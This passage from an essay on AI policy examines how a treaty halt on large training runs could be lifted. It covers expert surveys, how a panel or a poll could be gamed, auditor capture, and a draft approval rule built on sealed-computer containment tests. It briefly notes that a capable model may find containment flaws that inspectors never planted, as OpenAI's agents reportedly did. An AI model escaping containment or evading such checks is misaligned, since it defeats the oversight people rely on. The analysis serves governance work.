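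The notice period is four months because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about that long. It would give the signatories time to respond to an outsider that had started building. A signatory that wanted to leave might already have the data centres, so the notice would give the others four months before it could legally begin a larger training run.

### Whose consensus, and about what?

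The Statement on Superintelligence calls for "broad scientific consensus" without specifying which scientists must agree, what share of them, or on what question. In 2023, Katja Grace and her colleagues surveyed people who had published at leading AI conferences. Scher and colleagues report that 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance that AI able to outperform humans at every task would turn out extremely badly. Grace's team got figures of up to 51% with other wordings of the question about catastrophe.

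Wording mattered even more for dates. The same survey's combined forecast gave a 50% chance that by 2047 machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. When the researchers asked instead about automating every occupation, which sounds nearly equivalent, the date was 2116, 69 years later.

The AAAI, a scientific society for AI, came closer to asking about a pause until AI is proven safe. In its 2025 survey of 475 people, mostly academics, 70% opposed halting research on artificial general intelligence (AGI) until full safety and control mechanisms existed. Yet 77% thought that designing systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit should take priority over pursuing AGI directly. A company opposing a halt and a campaigner urging caution could each cite one of these figures as a consensus. Neither figure measures how many researchers think superintelligence would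 be safe, and both surveys predate the models of 2026.

Experts still disagree widely about what is coming. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, and Daniel Kokotajlo gives more than 50%. They agreed that this was not a huge difference and that society needs a plan in either case. A panel might therefore agree on a particular safeguard long before it agreed on the probability of catastrophe.

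The choice of experts also affects the result. Safety researchers have studied the danger most closely, but many entered the field because they were worried. AI company employees know the newest models best, but they often own shares in their employer. A random sample of AI researchers would include many people who have never worked on safety or frontier models.

No particular share of experts counts as a consensus, and even a large share can depend on whether you count those who take no position. John Cook and his colleagues examined the abstracts of 11,944 climate papers in 2013. Among those that took a position, 97% agreed that people were causing global warming. But two-thirds took no position, so the papers that agreed made up only a third of all those examined. Climate papers mostly took no position because the matter was no longer in dispute, whereas a researcher who says nothing about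 whether superintelligence is safe may not know.

### How to game a panel

A named panel would be easier to consult than a whole field, but also easier to influence. If the panel had 15 members and lifting a halt took 12 votes, a company that wanted the halt lifted would need 12 members on its side, while an opponent would need only four to keep it in place.

Even three determined opponents would greatly reduce the chance of approving a safe system. If each honest member has an independent 90% chance of recognising that a system is safe, 15 honest members would approve it about 94% of the time. If three members always voted no, the other 12 would all have to vote yes, which would happen only 28% of the time.

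Companies could gain from three seats too. Suppose the system is dangerous, but the evidence is so confusing that each honest member has a 50% chance of voting to approve it. Fifteen honest members would let it through about 2% of the time. If three members always voted yes, that would rise to 7%. (Real experts read the same evidence and tend to make the same mistakes, so the chance of a wrong approval could be much higher.)

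A company could sway the experts without bribing them, by funding their research, offering them jobs, or choosing which test results they see. Opponents could demand one more study each time the last one came out well. Each side could also try to influence how the question is worded. Companies would want the panel to judge a narrow list of known dangers, while opponents would want it to rule out every danger.

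If developers can choose between competing judges, they may look for a lenient one. *Response to coordinated pausing* warns that auditing firms could lower their standards to win AI companies' business. In an experiment published in 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues tested a remedy in factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory met the limit, and the factories cut their pollution.

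An AI regulator could copy all three measures, but rechecking would be hardest, because nobody has an independent instrument for measuring a model's intentions. The Gujarat researchers could simply measure a chimney again. The regulator could at least recheck whether a computer was sealed off or whether the logs were complete.

### How to measure public consent

"Strong public buy-in" might mean a poll result, a legislative vote or a referendum. Polls are quick, but their results depend on the wording of the questions and how the answers are grouped, as the 64% figure from 2025 showed.

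A government could also repeat a poll until it got the answer it wanted. Suppose a treaty requires 60% support in a poll of 1,000 people, and true support is 58%. One poll has about a 10% chance of reaching 60% by luck. With a new poll every month, the government has about a 72% chance of reaching 60% at least once within a year. The treaty would therefore have to fix the wording, the date and the pollster in advance.

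A legislature votes on a published text, and voters know whom to blame. But a country may need its legislature's consent to enter a treaty but not to leave it. The US Senate approved the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty by 88 votes to 2 in 1972, and President George W. Bush withdrew from it thirty years later without a vote. Drafters who want elected representatives to decide when a halt ends have to write that into the text. In China, a vote would add little evidence of public consent, since the legislature approves what the leadership proposes.

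Governments can ask the public directly in a referendum, but the options on the ballot can strongly influence the result. In 1980, Swedes voted on three plans for phasing out nuclear power, with no option to keep it permanently. Parliament then set 2010 as the end date, but Swedish reactors are still running.

In September 1990, Swiss voters approved a ten-year moratorium on new nuclear plants with 54.5% of the vote and, on the same day, rejected a complete phase-out. The moratorium expired in 2000, and in 2003 voters decided against renewing it. In 2017, six years after the Fukushima accident, they approved a law that banned new plants. Many people evidently saw a difference between a temporary halt and a ban, and voters could later withdraw their consent to either. None of these votes required anybody to show that reactors had become safer or more dangerous.

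### Conditions about something smaller

A halt is easier to end if its condition concerns one danger, one safeguard or one training run. Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, argued in 2023 that developers should keep going until standard tests found a dangerous ability, then pause until they had shown that it wouldn't lead to harm. For example, a developer might have to stop once its model could do 80% of the subtasks involved in copying itself to other computers, with 80% reliability. Stopping before the model could do every subtask would leave some margin for error.

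Shah thought waiting to pause would give researchers more capable models to study, and that more people would support a pause once the danger was visible. He conceded that a blanket limit is easier to explain and harder to game. Events since then have weakened his case for waiting. Anthropic's thresholds proved ambiguous, and the Hugging Face break-in would already have set off any reasonable hacking trigger for a pause. Once it began, developers would face the same question as in any other pause, which is how much evidence is enough to resume.

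*Coordinated Pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) adds that when one developer's model fails a test, the others should also pause related work. They would all resume only after adding safeguards and reaching set safety thresholds. This would stop rivals from overtaking the company that reported the problem, but in the voluntary version only public pressure would enforce the pause.

Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, proposes that companies pause further algorithmic progress until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). He puts the chance of an AI takeover within a year closer to 10% than to 1%. He fears that if developers found a serious problem in a very powerful model and tried to delay its release, somebody would steal the model or the methods for building it. Good security would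 therefore make it possible to pause later.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, summarises the proposal differently, as a pause until both "security and alignment" are ready. Adding alignment makes the condition nearly as open-ended as the Statement's. Inspectors can test security by trying to steal what it protects, although RAND's highest security standard is currently out of reach. Alignment has no comparable test, and Christiano thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence.

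Geoffrey Irving thinks a company could stop first and resume if its competitors didn't follow. It could define the pause in terms of its own teams and projects, which would be easier than negotiating a definition with everyone else. Irving was answering the blogger Scott Alexander, who had criticised the strategy of "stop unilaterally and raise awareness". Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, notes that Alexander supports a global pause and objects only to campaigners who focus mainly or entirely on getting companies to stop alone.

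The usual alternative is for a company to promise that it will pause if its rivals do. Irving doubts that such promises are easier to get, because they commit the company to act on ambiguous evidence about what its competitors are doing. That is a good objection, but his own plan needs similar evidence after the company has paused, when it has to decide whether a rival that stops large training runs but continues small ones has followed. It would help to set a deadline, for example by announcing that the company will resume after 90 days unless two named competitors have stopped the same kinds of work. This condition would still have nothing to do with safety, so the pause could end before anyone had learned anything.

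Anthropic set itself a looser condition in November 2026. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company postponed pretraining, the first and usually the largest stage of training, for its next model until at least January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Dario Amodei as saying that the company wanted "a higher standard of alignment and security" than it had. In the quoted passage, he didn't say what would show that Anthropic had reached that standard. One commenter asked whether the company might simply have finished one round of pretraining and moved its chips to later stages. Another replied that an employee would probably expose a fake pause. Outsiders would depend less on an employee speaking up if Anthropic had published the standard and let someone else apply it.

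In June, Anthropic asked for a way to pause if AI began improving itself faster than society could manage, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic calls for plan to pause AI development if society struggles* (2026). The speed of self-improvement is at least partly measurable, but what society can manage is much harder to define and would probably differ between a bank and a school.

Approving training runs one at a time avoids a single decision about the whole field. Under the treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted, each training run in the monitored range below the ceiling would need approval, and governments could change both the ceiling and the lower threshold after the treaty took effect. They could therefore ease the halt by raising the thresholds, without deciding whether anyone had met the four conditions for ending it. This would be useful if evidence arrived gradually, but it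 would also let a government under commercial pressure end the halt in small steps.

### A draft condition

Suppose governments have capped training runs at 10^27 FLOP and want to let developers apply for somewhat larger ones. They could define the cap in other ways. *AI breakout time* mentions a freeze at the current frontier, a list of dangerous capabilities and a limit on how many chips anyone may own, but prefers a limit based on how long a skilled team would need to get past it. Computation is easier to measure, so the draft uses that. (All its numbers are invented.)

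| Part | Draft wording |
|---|---|
| Object | One training run of up to 3 × 10^27 FLOP on sealed computers. Releasing the model needs a separate application. |
| Evidence | A safety case from the developer, a reply from paid critics, and reports from two outside teams that have tried to break the containment |
| Threshold | The teams have found at least 18 of 20 flaws that inspectors planted, the developer has fixed every real flaw they found, and no known objection to the safety case remains unanswered. |
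| Judge | Fifteen experts, whom the regulator draws by lot from an agreed list and pays from a common fund. Twelve must agree to approve or refuse. |
| Deadline | 180 days after a complete application |
| Default | Still to be decided |

The planted flaws show how far to trust a clean report, because a team that misses half of them has probably missed real ones too. But the inspectors can plant only the kinds of flaw they have thought of, and a capable model may find others, as OpenAI's agents did. Under the draft, the experts have to decide only whether this model will stay inside this building while people study it, which is a much smaller question than whether superintelligence is safe.

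Suppose nine of them vote to approve the run and six vote to refuse it. Neither side has 12 votes, so when the deadline passes, the default determines whether the run goes ahead.

| Default after 180 days | Result of the 9–6 vote | Who benefits from a deadlock |
|---|---|---|
| The run remains forbidden | The halt continues | Opponents, who need only four votes |
| The run may start | Training begins on day 181 | The developer, who needs only four votes |
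| Governments must vote in public within 60 days, by simple majority | Governments decide and have to defend the decision | Whoever has more governments on their side |

Under the first default, if a developer applies once a year and has a 10% chance each time of winning 12 votes, there is a 35% chance that the halt will still be in place after ten years and a 12% chance after twenty. If no available evidence could persuade 12 of the experts, the halt is a permanent ban. Under the second default, the same safety condition, evidence and split vote produce a delay of six months.

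The third default puts pressure on governments to decide, but they might tie or refuse to vote, so the treaty would still need a final rule for that case. The default could also differ between steps, as it does in American drug law. An AI treaty could let small, sealed experiments begin if the regulator missed its deadline, but forbid larger runs and releases until the regulator approved them. That seems sensible as long as a failed experiment would stay contained.

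To prevent a permanent ban by neglect, governments could add a sunset clause to the whole treaty, so that it would end after, say, ten years unless they renewed it. But whether a rule survives its sunset depends partly on how lawmakers have to renew it. The US ban on certain semi-automatic "assault weapons" expired in 2004, after ten years, because Congress didn't vote to renew it, although polls showed most Americans wanted to keep it. The US budget clause against heritable genome editing expires every year, and Congress has renewed it for about a decade as part of much larger spending bills. A sunset clause for AI would make governments reconsider the halt only if they had to vote on it separately, with the latest evidence in front of them.
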